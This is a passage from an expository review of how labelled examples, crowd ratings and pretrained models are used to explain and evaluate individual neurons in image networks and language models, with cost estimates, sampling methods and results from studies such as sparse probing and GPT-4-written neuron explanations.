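Correlation did best in the tests of scores, but it needs a label for every image in the probing dataset. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen and colleagues calculate that using people instead of SigLIP to supply these labels would cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron. Their probing dataset has 50,000 images, each image needs three raters, and each judgement costs $0.004. They wanted to check 1,000 explanations, which would cost about $600,000 at that rate.

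Earlier studies kept annotation costs down by showing raters only the images that activate a neuron most, which favours overly broad explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues instead looked for a small sample that could represent the whole range of activations.

### Choosing which images to rate

A small random sample works badly because most concepts are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a heron, and a neuron's activation is 8 on each of them. To calculate the correlation, we need the activation multiplied by the label, averaged over all images, where the label is 1 for a heron and 0 for anything else. The true average is 10 × 8 / 1,000, or 0.08. If we label only 20 random images, there is an 82% chance that none of them shows a heron, which gives an estimate of 0. If exactly one does, the estimate is 8/20, or 0.4, which is five times the true average.

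Importance sampling draws the promising images more often and then gives them less weight to make up for it. Suppose a model picks out 40 images that might show a heron, including all ten that do. We take 80% of our draws from these 40 and 20% from the whole set:

| | Chance per draw | Chance per draw in a random sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 40 picked images | 0.0202 | 0.001 | 0.001 / 0.0202 = 0.0495 |
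| Each of the other 960 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.001 / 0.0002 = 5 |

Twenty draws now include four herons on average, which gives an estimate of 4 × 8 × 0.0495 / 20, or 0.079. Three herons would give 0.059, and five would give 0.099. The chance of drawing none is 1%.

In the study, SigLIP picks the images. The chance of drawing image x is

q(x) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 × p(x),

where p(x) is the same for every image and q_SigLIP(x) is proportional to the size of the neuron's activation multiplied by SigLIP's estimate for the concept, both measured from their averages. If SigLIP's estimates were perfect, q_SigLIP would give the least variable estimate possible. The 20% of draws from the whole set give every image a chance, so the estimate stays right on average even where SigLIP is wrong.

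But being right on average is not much help in a single sample. If the model had overlooked one of the ten herons and we happened to draw it, its weight of 5 would add 2 to an estimate that should be 0.08. *Beyond Top Activations* includes a test of how much this matters. The researchers took 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50, used ImageNet's own labels as the truth, and estimated each correlation from 180 images. The error is the average difference from the true correlation, as a percentage of it:

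| How well SigLIP detects the concept (AUC) | Neurons | Error, random sample | Error, importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Importance sampling works very well for concepts that SigLIP already recognises, but it hardly helps with concepts that SigLIP doesn't recognise, which are the ones where a human check is most useful.

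Overall, the method needs about 13 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a first version of the study, reported a reduction of about 30 times. That version tested the method with real raters on only five neurons, all with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard". The final version used ten neurons and twice as many images for each.

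### Correcting for rater error

On those ten neurons, crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. At that rate, wrong marks far outnumber correct ones when a concept is rare. If 50 of 50,000 images show a heron, a single rater with this error rate would correctly mark about 38 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. A majority vote among three raters would still be wrong for 13% of images.

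The researchers therefore calculate how probable it is that the concept is present, given the ratings R:

P(present | R) = P(R | present) P(present) / [P(R | present) P(present) + P(R | absent) P(absent)].

P(present) is the probability before anyone has rated the image, called the prior. The other terms follow from the error rate. If two of three raters say yes, for example, P(R | present) is 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.23. The result depends heavily on the prior:

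| Prior | Two of three raters say yes | All three say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

In one version of the analysis, the prior is 0.05 for every image, so the result depends on the human ratings alone. In the other, SigLIP supplies the prior. The second version was more accurate in the tests, with an average error of about 20% compared with 25%, but it gives SigLIP a lot of influence. If SigLIP gives a probability of 1% that an image shows a heron, three raters who all see one can raise it to 27% at most.

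Sampling and error correction together cut the cost about 40-fold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160 for all 1,000 explanations. Better raters might have reduced it further. The raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 at chance level, 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.27 for one network and 0.19 for the other. When three of the researchers rated images for the ten test neurons, they reached 0.77, compared with 0.40 for crowd workers. Some of the disagreement in the main study came from the explanations, because MAIA sometimes produced the description "Undetermined Selectivity", and nobody can say which images show that.

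### How the methods ranked

The study covered 100 random neurons in the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. For each explanation, three raters judged 180 images. They saw 15 images at a time and were paid five cents per set to select those that contained the concept. The platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, charged an additional one-cent fee.

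The researchers couldn't afford to test every method this way, so they first scored eight of them using only SigLIP's labels. Each method could give only one concept per neuron, because every additional concept would need its own ratings. These are the average correlations:

| Method | Main source of labels | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, class labels | People | 0.179 | 0.270 |
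| INVERT | People | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| Network Dissection | People | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MILAN | People | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | Model | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Model | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| MAIA | Model | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Model | 0.153 | 0.105 |

Network Dissection and MILAN were at a disadvantage. Both are designed to use activation maps, but the transformer's neurons each gave a single number, which the researchers copied to every position. Broden also lacks most of the animal species that neurons in the late layers of an ImageNet network respond to. The researchers think Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained to recognise scenes.

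Five methods went on to the crowd study:

| Method | ResNet-50, ratings only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, ratings only | ViT-B/16, with SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
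| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first on both networks, probably because it is the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. But its concepts come from SigLIP, so a SigLIP prior is likely to agree with them. When only the ratings were used, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either network.

The ratings-only columns are therefore the fairer test of human labels. INVERT is the only one of the five methods that searches human labels, and on ResNet-50 it scores about the same as CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. On the transformer it scores 0.03 lower than CLIP-Dissect, with a standard error of 0.014 on each score. This is weak evidence against human labels, especially as INVERT also uses a different list of candidates and a different scoring rule, which favours narrow concepts.

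Linear Explanations with human class labels had the second-highest average in the preliminary round, but the researchers did not include it in the crowd study. Adding it would have cost about $430 and made the study a much better test, because people would have judged the same method with both human labels and pseudo-labels.

The researchers ran another test that used neither raters nor SigLIP's scores. For each class in three other image collections, they found the ResNet-50 neuron whose explanation was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well the neuron detected that class. Linear Explanations with SigLIP again came first on all three, though only by 0.001 on Places365. INVERT beat CLIP-Dissect on CIFAR-100 (an AUC of 0.733 against 0.727) but lost on CIFAR-10 (0.751 against 0.763) and Places365 (0.679 against 0.726). Places365 consists of scenes, and few of INVERT's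 ImageNet labels are for scenes.

MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did no better than the simpler methods, even though they can write much more detailed descriptions. The researchers attribute this to the two methods' inconsistency and their focus on the strongest activations, which makes the descriptions too specific. The language models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, so newer models may well be more consistent.

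All the scores are low. Rater errors lower them, and so does the limit of one concept per neuron, since some neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in ResNet-50 was active on both trains and invertebrates. A few neurons in the transformer scored above 0.5, including one that seemed to be active only on ibexes and mountain goats.

The human ratings may not have been worth buying. On the ten test neurons, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per neuron, and the main study collected only 540 per explanation. Ratings alone became the best option above about 1,000 per neuron. But the concepts in this test were ImageNet classes, which SigLIP classifies well. For medical scans, far fewer ratings might be enough to beat SigLIP if the raters were doctors.

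### Which descriptions people prefer

People may also prefer a description for reasons other than how well it predicts activations. *Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024) compared human descriptions with those from GPT-4 and from ECII, the program behind Concept Induction, for 45 pairs of image sets from ADE20K. Each set had eight images of one kind of scene, such as bakeries in one set and apartment buildings in the other. Each description listed seven concepts meant to show what the first set had that the second did not.

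GPT-4 and ECII received the same human object tags. The human descriptions came from three people who looked at the images themselves, and the lists gave priority to concepts that all three mentioned. Barua and colleagues recruited 300 crowd workers, paid them $5 each for about 40 minutes, and had them choose between two descriptions at a time.

| Comparison | Choices | Share for the first |
|---|---|---|
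| Human or ECII | 3,282 to 693 | 83% |
| Human or GPT-4 | 2,762 to 1,213 | 69% |
| GPT-4 or ECII | 2,514 to 1,461 | 63% |

These totals exclude 35 people who failed more than one of the five attention checks. The article says that 253 people failed none and 22 failed one, which would make 310 participants including the 35 excluded. The 253 should probably be 243, since the analysis used answers from 265 people.

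Participants judged how well a list described a set of photographs, and no neurons were involved. Each set was a scene category, so naming the scene was usually the best answer. For the bakery, GPT-4 listed "Bakery Shop" and "Pastry Display", while ECII listed "Bread" and "Cake" along with "Ceiling", "Floor" and "Wall". If a neuron responded to bread wherever it appeared, ECII's list would contain the right answer and "Bakery Shop" would be misleading. The 63% is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 explains neurons better, though it fits with GPT-4's success at naming scenes in the comparison by Dalal and colleagues.

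Behind these averages, the results varied a lot from pair to pair. In the votes published by Barua and colleagues, ECII beat GPT-4 on 12 of the 45 pairs, and GPT-4 beat the human description on 8. For a beauty salon, GPT-4 wrongly listed "Public Transport" because the tags included "tram" and "trolley car" and it couldn't check them against the pictures. The people who wrote the human descriptions could see the pictures, which may explain part of their advantage. Comparing them with a model that can process images would be fairer.

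### What the labels cost

Dalal and colleagues needed extra tags on 1,050 ADE20K images to check their error margins. They divided the images into 35 batches of 30 and paid five workers $5 each per batch. The tags cost $875 before the platform's fees, or 83 cents per image.

The workers checked each image against a list of 33 concepts and combinations of concepts. That makes about 173,000 yes-or-no judgements at half a cent each, close to the $0.004 in the crowd study. The quality may differ because workers in the crowd study judged one concept at a time, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people miss many concepts when they work from a long list.

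Drawing masks takes far more work than assigning tags. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) reports that a single expert annotated all 25,210 images, outlining about 29 segments in each, or roughly 730,000 in total. The paper gives no hours or price, but even at ten seconds per outline, the work would take about 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

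A single expert, rather than a crowd, annotated the images to keep the labels consistent. When the expert annotated 61 images again six months later, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. Differences in outlines, differences in names, and objects missed in one of the rounds each accounted for about a third of the rest. Two experienced outside annotators labelled 20 of the images, and their labels differed from the expert's on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels. For the better of the two, most of the difference came from objects left unlabelled.

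These figures help answer a question that La Rosa and Gilpin's experiment left open, which is how much explanations would change if other people drew the masks. They could change a great deal, since missing labels can make a correct explanation score below a wrong one. A cheaper set of masks might save money on outlines but reduce accuracy.

Broden was cheap to make for its size because most of its labels came from existing collections. MILAN needed about 60,000 new descriptions. At six cents each, the price of one task in the crowd study, they would have cost $3,600. The actual cost was probably higher, since those tasks take only about 15 seconds and writing a description surely takes longer.

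Pretrained models have a different pattern of costs:

| When the cost arises | Human labels | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Once per dataset | About 730,000 outlines for ADE20K | About 20 minutes for SigLIP to process 50,000 images |
| For each new concept | $600 to tag 50,000 images with three raters each | Almost nothing |
| For each neuron | About 2 seconds of computing for Network Dissection or INVERT | From 0.15 seconds for CLIP-Dissect to 7.5 minutes for MAIA, plus $0.65–1.16 in fees for GPT-4o |
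| For each new field | New images and expert annotators | A specialised model, if one exists |

The cost gap between human and automated labelling is widest for new concepts. Tagging ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with 1,000 concepts would cost about $600,000 at crowd prices. SigLIP can do the same job in 20 minutes, which would cost $1 even at $3 an hour for a rented graphics processor.

For each additional neuron, human labels can be cheaper. At $0.65 per neuron, MAIA's fees for the 2,048 neurons in one layer of ResNet-50 would be about $1,330. That is more than Dalal and colleagues paid for their tags, which anyone could reuse for other networks. Searching human labels can be slow, though. Compositional explanations took about 92 hours for the same layer, and the version with five activation ranges would take about 275 hours, slightly longer than MAIA.

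Language models can also check explanations in place of people. The research group EleutherAI has a model read an explanation and pick out which of several texts activate the neuron. This takes less text and a smaller model than predicting the activation for every word.

In a specialised field, the annotators' pay matters most. Workers in the study by Dalal and colleagues spent about 80 seconds on each image. At that speed, one doctor would need about 23 hours to go through 1,050 scans, which would cost about $2,300 at an assumed $100 an hour. A hospital or a company could afford this, but it would cover only 33 concepts, with one doctor's opinion on each scan.

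Some of these prices and times are not comparable. Dalal and colleagues bought labels for images, whereas the $2,160 in the crowd study paid for judgements of 1,000 particular explanations. The computing times leave out training the pretrained models and labelling Broden, and they depend on the hardware and the version of the method. Describe-and-Dissect took 39 seconds per neuron in its developers' test but about 97 seconds here, with a different language model.

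### How many examples are enough

Fewer labels would cost less, so it matters how many a reliable explanation needs. Yan and colleagues derived limits on sampling error that shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, so halving the error takes four times as many inputs. They also show that to guarantee a search finds the best concept, the sample must be large enough to keep the error below half the gap between the best concept and the runner-up.

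For IoU, a list of 1,000 concepts and a probability of 95%, their formula gives these numbers:

| Gap in IoU between the best concept and the runner-up | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,100 |
| 0.05 | 8,500 |
| 0.01 | 212,000 |

Only inputs that activate the neuron, show the concept or both count towards these totals. If 5% of the images meet this condition, even the first row requires a dataset of about 42,000 images. The formula assumes the worst case, and far fewer images may be enough in practice. When Bykov and colleagues added a "Chinese text" label to INVERT's dataset, 50 images were enough to change the explanation, because the concept fitted the neuron so much better than any other. But with IoU scores as low as those reported earlier, the gaps between concepts must often be tiny, and no affordable number of labels could show which concept fits best in those cases.

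A longer list of concepts hardly changes the number of images needed. With 10,000 concepts instead of 1,000, the number in the first row rises only from 2,100 to 2,600. The labelling cost still grows tenfold, because someone has to check every image for every concept. This is a strong argument for using pseudo-labels to narrow down the list and human labels to decide between the last few candidates.

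Estimates of P(active | concept) and AUC are uncertain when the concept is rare. When Yan and colleagues simulated a concept that appears in 0.1% of inputs and a neuron that is active on 5%, the errors in these two scores were much larger than those in IoU and P(concept | active). In a sample of 10,000 inputs, P(active | concept) is estimated from only the ten or so that show the concept, while P(concept | active) is estimated from the 500 or so that activate the neuron.

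Yan and colleagues also tested stability on real neurons. They resampled the probing dataset 100 times and ran Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on each version to explain neurons in ResNet-50. Network Dissection's explanations were more consistent than CLIP-Dissect's and mostly named concrete objects. CLIP-Dissect's explanations included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", although it also found "birding" for a neuron where Network Dissection had missed it.

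Yan and colleagues suggest that masks make the answers steadier because they show where in the image a concept is. The list of concepts could explain the difference just as well. A long list of English words contains many near-synonyms, and one can replace another as the answer when the images change slightly, while Broden has only one word for most things. A short list can also produce wrong answers that are stable, because if Broden has no word for what a neuron detects, the search may return the same substitute in all 100 runs.

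## Labelled examples in explaining language-model neurons

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from image networks. With a language model, a researcher can start from a concept, such as French text, and look for neurons that respond to it. This requires text labelled to show where the concept occurs. A researcher can also start from a neuron and look for what it responds to. This can begin with unlabelled text and a record of the neuron's activations, and labels may be used only to check the answer.

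### From a concept to its neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from concepts and used a method called sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success shows only that the information is somewhere in the layer. A sparse probe can use at most k neurons. It calculates

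w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ + b,

where a₁ to aₖ are the activations of the chosen neurons, and predicts that the concept is present if the result is above zero. With k = 1, the search finds the single neuron that best separates text with the concept from text without it.

The method works as follows:

1. Collect tokens or passages with labels that indicate whether the concept is present.
2. Run them through the language model and record the activations of every neuron in a layer.
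3. Keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between the two groups.
4. Choose the best k of these. A layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion sets of three, so trying them all is slow. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm that provably finds the best set. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons and repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights.
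5. Calculate F1 on labelled text that the probe has not seen.

They did this for more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts included parts of speech, compound words, the language of a document, the programming language of a file and the occupation of a person. Many of these labels don't require an annotator, because the source of a document usually indicates its language and a program can check whether a word is in capitals.

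Labels on text, like labels on images, can be more or less precise about location. A label on each token works like a mask, and a label on a whole document works like a tag. To find neurons for French, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over a passage. This average can't distinguish a neuron for French in general from one for French nouns, so they then looked at the activations on individual tokens to rule out the second possibility.

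One neuron they found this way responds to code in the Go programming language. It is active on the word "return" only in Go, although many programming languages use that word. They also tested whether the model relies on some of these neurons. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised its prediction error on French text by 8% and left other languages nearly unaffected. In the largest model, removing a French neuron raised the error by only 0.2%, perhaps because other neurons partly serve the same function.

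### What the labelled text leaves out

A neuron can separate labelled examples of a concept from counterexamples almost perfectly and still respond to unrelated text. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security". Their labelled set contrasted each compound with phrases that contain only one of its two words. They found many single neurons that made this distinction almost without error, but on a wider range of text the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

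One of these neurons, in the smallest model, responds to "prime factors". When Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated the neuron most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher would explain it as a neuron for "prime factors" from the labelled set, or for a piece of German spelling from the strongest examples alone, and either explanation would miss most of what activates it.

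The model can still recognise "social security" by combining such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that all respond to the phrase but otherwise respond to different things. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. This is the superposition described in the first section, and no label for a single neuron would have revealed it.

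A high F1 can be misleading if the labelled set contains too few examples without the concept. For example, a hypothetical neuron might be active on 960 of 1,000 labelled tokens from paper titles and 20 of 1,000 other tokens, which gives an F1 of 0.97. If ordinary text has 100 other tokens for every title token, the neuron will be active on 2,000 other tokens for every 960 title tokens, and P(concept | active) will be only 32%. Gurnee and colleagues found a real neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for titles, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which the label "title" did not include.

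The choice of contrasting examples also determines which concepts a probe can tell apart. A neuron for people in general will look like a neuron for politicians if the labelled set contains politicians' names and random words, and so will a neuron for politics in general if the set contains only the names of politicians and other people. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to athletes in particular sports. When they averaged the activations for every token in the vocabulary, most of these neurons turned out to respond to anything about the sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

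### From a neuron to an explanation

Sparse probing can't find a concept that nobody thought to label. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, started from the neurons instead. They used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of this kind in GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, who later modified the method, describe it in these steps:

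1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Select the five excerpts that contain the highest activations.
3. Give GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens and activations, together with some worked examples, and have it write a short explanation.
4. Give the explanation to another copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, and have it predict the neuron's activations on excerpts that the first copy did not see.
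5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the explanation's score.

The worked examples in the third step show GPT-4 what a finished explanation looks like. Each one pairs a neuron's activations with a description, so they are labelled explanations rather than labelled concepts. Nobody has marked which tokens in the new excerpts show which concept, so GPT-4 has to infer this. The same few examples are used for every neuron, so the method needs almost no labelling.

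Suppose that an invented neuron is active on two words of the sentence "The museum closes every Monday and at Christmas":

| Word | Actual activation | Predicted from "days of the week" | Predicted from "days of the week and holidays" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| "Christmas" | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| The other six words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | – | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The fuller explanation gets the higher score, but the one that misses half of the active words still gets 0.77.

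Real scores were mostly much lower. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, a small fraction of the total. It describes most of these as "not very interesting", and people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Scores were lower for neurons in larger models and later layers. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give an average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10, even when half of the scoring excerpts came from the strongest activations.

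Some of the failures came from how the prompt presented the evidence. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and activations with the plain text of each excerpt, followed by its most strongly activating tokens. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.21, and the researchers' own ratings of the explanations rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4, neither changed significantly. On randomly chosen neurons, however, the average score was about 0.12 for both models.

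### Testing the explanations on constructed sentences

An explanation can score highly and still be inaccurate, partly because excerpts chosen for their strong activations rarely show that an explanation is too broad. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) therefore constructed labelled sentences to test the explanations. They randomly selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that, by their count, had scored at least 0.8.

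To measure P(active | concept), they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. The neuron was active on 64% of these. To measure P(concept | active), they searched a large body of text for phrases that activate the neuron. GPT-3.5 judged that only 50% of these phrases fit the explanation. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when they paired explanations with random neurons.

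The explanations were therefore much better than chance, but wrong about as often as they were right. One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, so some of the phrases outside the explanation may have activated the neuron only slightly. A higher threshold might have raised P(concept | active).

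F1 had almost no correlation with the original score (−0.1). All 300 explanations had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a relation is hard to detect in such a narrow range, so this is limited evidence against the score. But it means that users can't pick out the reliable explanations by taking those with the very highest scores.

Huang and colleagues also trained probes on several neurons at once, choosing those whose explanations were most similar in meaning. The table gives the F1 of these probes and of probes on random neurons:

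| Neurons in the probe | Similar explanations | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the explanations made little difference. This is also a reason to be cautious about sparse probing with a large k, since a classifier trained on labelled examples can extract something useful from almost any group of neurons. If half of the test sentences showed the concept, a classifier that always predicted its presence would have an F1 of 0.67.

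A further test measured whether the neurons affect what the model writes. Huang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a model should complete with 2024. If selected neurons instead receive the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is", and those neurons carry the year, the model should write 2001. The tests that Huang and colleagues ran on GPT-2 XL involved converting units, comparing numbers, changing verb tenses and naming capital cities. They compared three ways to select the neurons:

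- by GPT-4's explanation;
- by how strongly each neuron's activation was associated with words that show the concept;
- at random.

Neurons selected by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random ones, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons selected by their activations on words known to show the concept had far more effect in every test. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. This is good evidence that labelled examples help to find the neurons a model uses for a given concept, but it overstates the advantage because Huang and colleagues selected and tested these neurons on the same inputs. The neurons also worked only in groups of hundreds, and Huang and colleagues found no single neuron that could change the answer in any task.

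Some explanations were too vague to test fairly. More than 30% of the explanations by Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". Given the explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether the neuron should respond to "mozzarella" or to "lasagne". To build a labelled set, the researcher has to decide which examples count, and others can then inspect that decision.

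### Newer ways to describe a neuron

The approach is still in use, though GPT-2 XL and GPT-4 are old models. In an October 2025 survey, Feldhus and Kopf found that later methods mostly extend it and that predicting activations with a simulator was still the most common automated test. They point out that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns as well as the quality of the explanation. The newer methods change what goes into an explanation more than they change the role of labels.

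PRISM, the method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's average activations, sorts them by meaning into five clusters, and has the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. One neuron in GPT-2 XL was labelled as possibly having a single meaning in Bills and colleagues' data, but PRISM found for it separate clusters of quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

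To test a description, PRISM's developers generate text that fits it and compare the neuron's activations with those on ordinary text, as CoSy does with images. They also ran the test with descriptions that belonged to other neurons:

| | Best of the five descriptions, AUC | Average of the five, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct neuron | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Descriptions from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

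Taking the best of five wrong descriptions already gives 0.65, so 0.85 is less impressive than it looks. The average of 0.65 suggests that most of the five descriptions fit only weakly. The number of clusters is also fixed, so a neuron gets five descriptions whether it has one role or ten. *NeuronScope*, which also allows several conditions per neuron, repeatedly revises each explanation by comparing it with recorded activations.

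Other methods describe what a neuron does to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, need no labelled text for this, and one of their methods needs no text at all. A neuron adds a fixed list of numbers v, scaled by its activation, to the model's internal state. They calculate

w = W · LayerNorm(v),

where W is the matrix with which the model turns its final state into a score for every token, and LayerNorm is the rescaling that it applies just before. The highest entries of w are the tokens that the neuron makes more likely. A language model then summarises the 50 highest and 50 lowest in a description. A second method raises the activation artificially on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most.

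The text that activates a component can differ in meaning from the words the component makes more likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a component that is active on text about business competition and makes words about war more likely. Together, the text and the words suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would not be apparent from either alone.

They tested the input side by having Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not. A description passed if the first five had the higher average activation, so a useless description would pass about half the time. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of descriptions based on activating text passed, compared with 71% of those based on w and 74% of those based on changed scores. The order reversed on tests of the component's effect on generated text, and combinations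 of the methods generally did best on both kinds of test. Like the test by Tigges and colleagues, the input test is lenient towards descriptions that are slightly too broad.

An explainer can also learn from examples of good explanations. The non-profit research lab Transluce had a language model write several descriptions of each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored them with a simulator and kept the best. Ninety percent of these descriptions passed Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, the highest share for any method. Transluce then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the top-scoring descriptions, and it wrote better ones than the larger commercial model GPT-4o-mini.

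This approach resembles MILAN, which also learned from labelled explanations, but people wrote them for MILAN. Here a language model wrote the descriptions and a simulator selected them, so the amount of training data is limited only by the available computing power. The trained model will also learn any consistent bias in the scoring. For example, if the simulator gives vague descriptions higher scores, a model trained only on the descriptions it selected will tend to produce vague ones too.

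### Concept Induction on news articles

Concept Induction, which reasons over human tags with a knowledge base, also has a version for text. In *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to sort news items into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. It was about 90% accurate. They then explained the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer.

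In the language-model version, Dalal and colleagues took the nouns most characteristic of the items that strongly activated each neuron, removed those that were also common in items that left it inactive, and matched the rest to entries in WordNet. This method uses no human tags and does not run ECII, the reasoning program used in the image version. They obtained labels for 53 neurons. They then had GPT-4 write 20 sentences containing each label and 20 without it, and used half of the sentences for a first test and half for a second.

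| Stage | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Received a label | 53 |
| Active on at least 80% of the label's sentences | 31 |
| Reached 80% again on new sentences | 25 |
| Significantly more active than on other sentences | 23 |

Each test used only ten sentences with the label, so 80% means eight out of ten. A neuron that responds to 70% of such sentences overall would pass a single test 38% of the time.

The statistical results also contain an error. For 20 of the 25 neurons, the z-score is −3.7796, the most extreme value possible with ten sentences of each kind. It requires every sentence with the label to activate the neuron more than every sentence without it. But for 15 of these 20 neurons, the published percentages show that some sentences with the label fell below the activation threshold while some without it exceeded it. Those 15 z-scores must be wrong, although the difference between the two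 groups may well be real.

The labels may be too narrow as well. Eight neurons each received the labels Iraq, Baghdad and the Gaza Strip, in varying order. For one of them, the published test sentences describe a car bomb in Baghdad and an airstrike in Gaza, while the contrasting sentences are about weather forecasting and a drug trial. A neuron for war, or for world news, would pass this test easily. Sentences about a war elsewhere, or about football in Iraq, would have been more informative. The study shows that useful labels can come from the text itself, but not how they compare with human labels.

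### Human labels and model labels for text

None of these text studies changes only the source of the labels, as La Rosa and Gilpin did with image masks, but some compare people's work with a model's.

Huang and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's test sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because a language model receives whole tokens rather than individual letters. A simple program can label such cases correctly, so they used one. They also removed the invalid and ambiguous sentences before the test. For everyday concepts in English, even a language model from 2023 was an accurate source of labels, and human checking could improve the labels only a little. The check did not cover the explanations that a search would produce from these sentences.

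Comparisons of human and model explanations disagree. OpenAI reported that people explained neurons in GPT-2 XL better than GPT-4 did. Atkinson and Feucht describe another method, SASC, which used GPT-3 to write explanations that scored higher than human ones. However, SASC explained combinations of neurons in the language model BERT, and GPT-3 also wrote the text used to test the explanations. This could favour SASC, because a model may interpret its own phrases more consistently than a person's.

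Feldhus and Kopf mention human-labelled collections of text such as CEBaB and sets of beer and hotel reviews in which people marked the aspects discussed. These are useful for testing whether a model represents a known concept, but like Broden they cover only a fixed list of concepts, and their lists are short.

Several other findings from images also hold for text. Oikarinen and colleagues included two versions of GPT-2 when they deleted and added labels, so their results on which scores detect a mistake cover text as well as images. Single neurons in language models can also have unrelated roles, and examining only the strongest activations can miss most of them.

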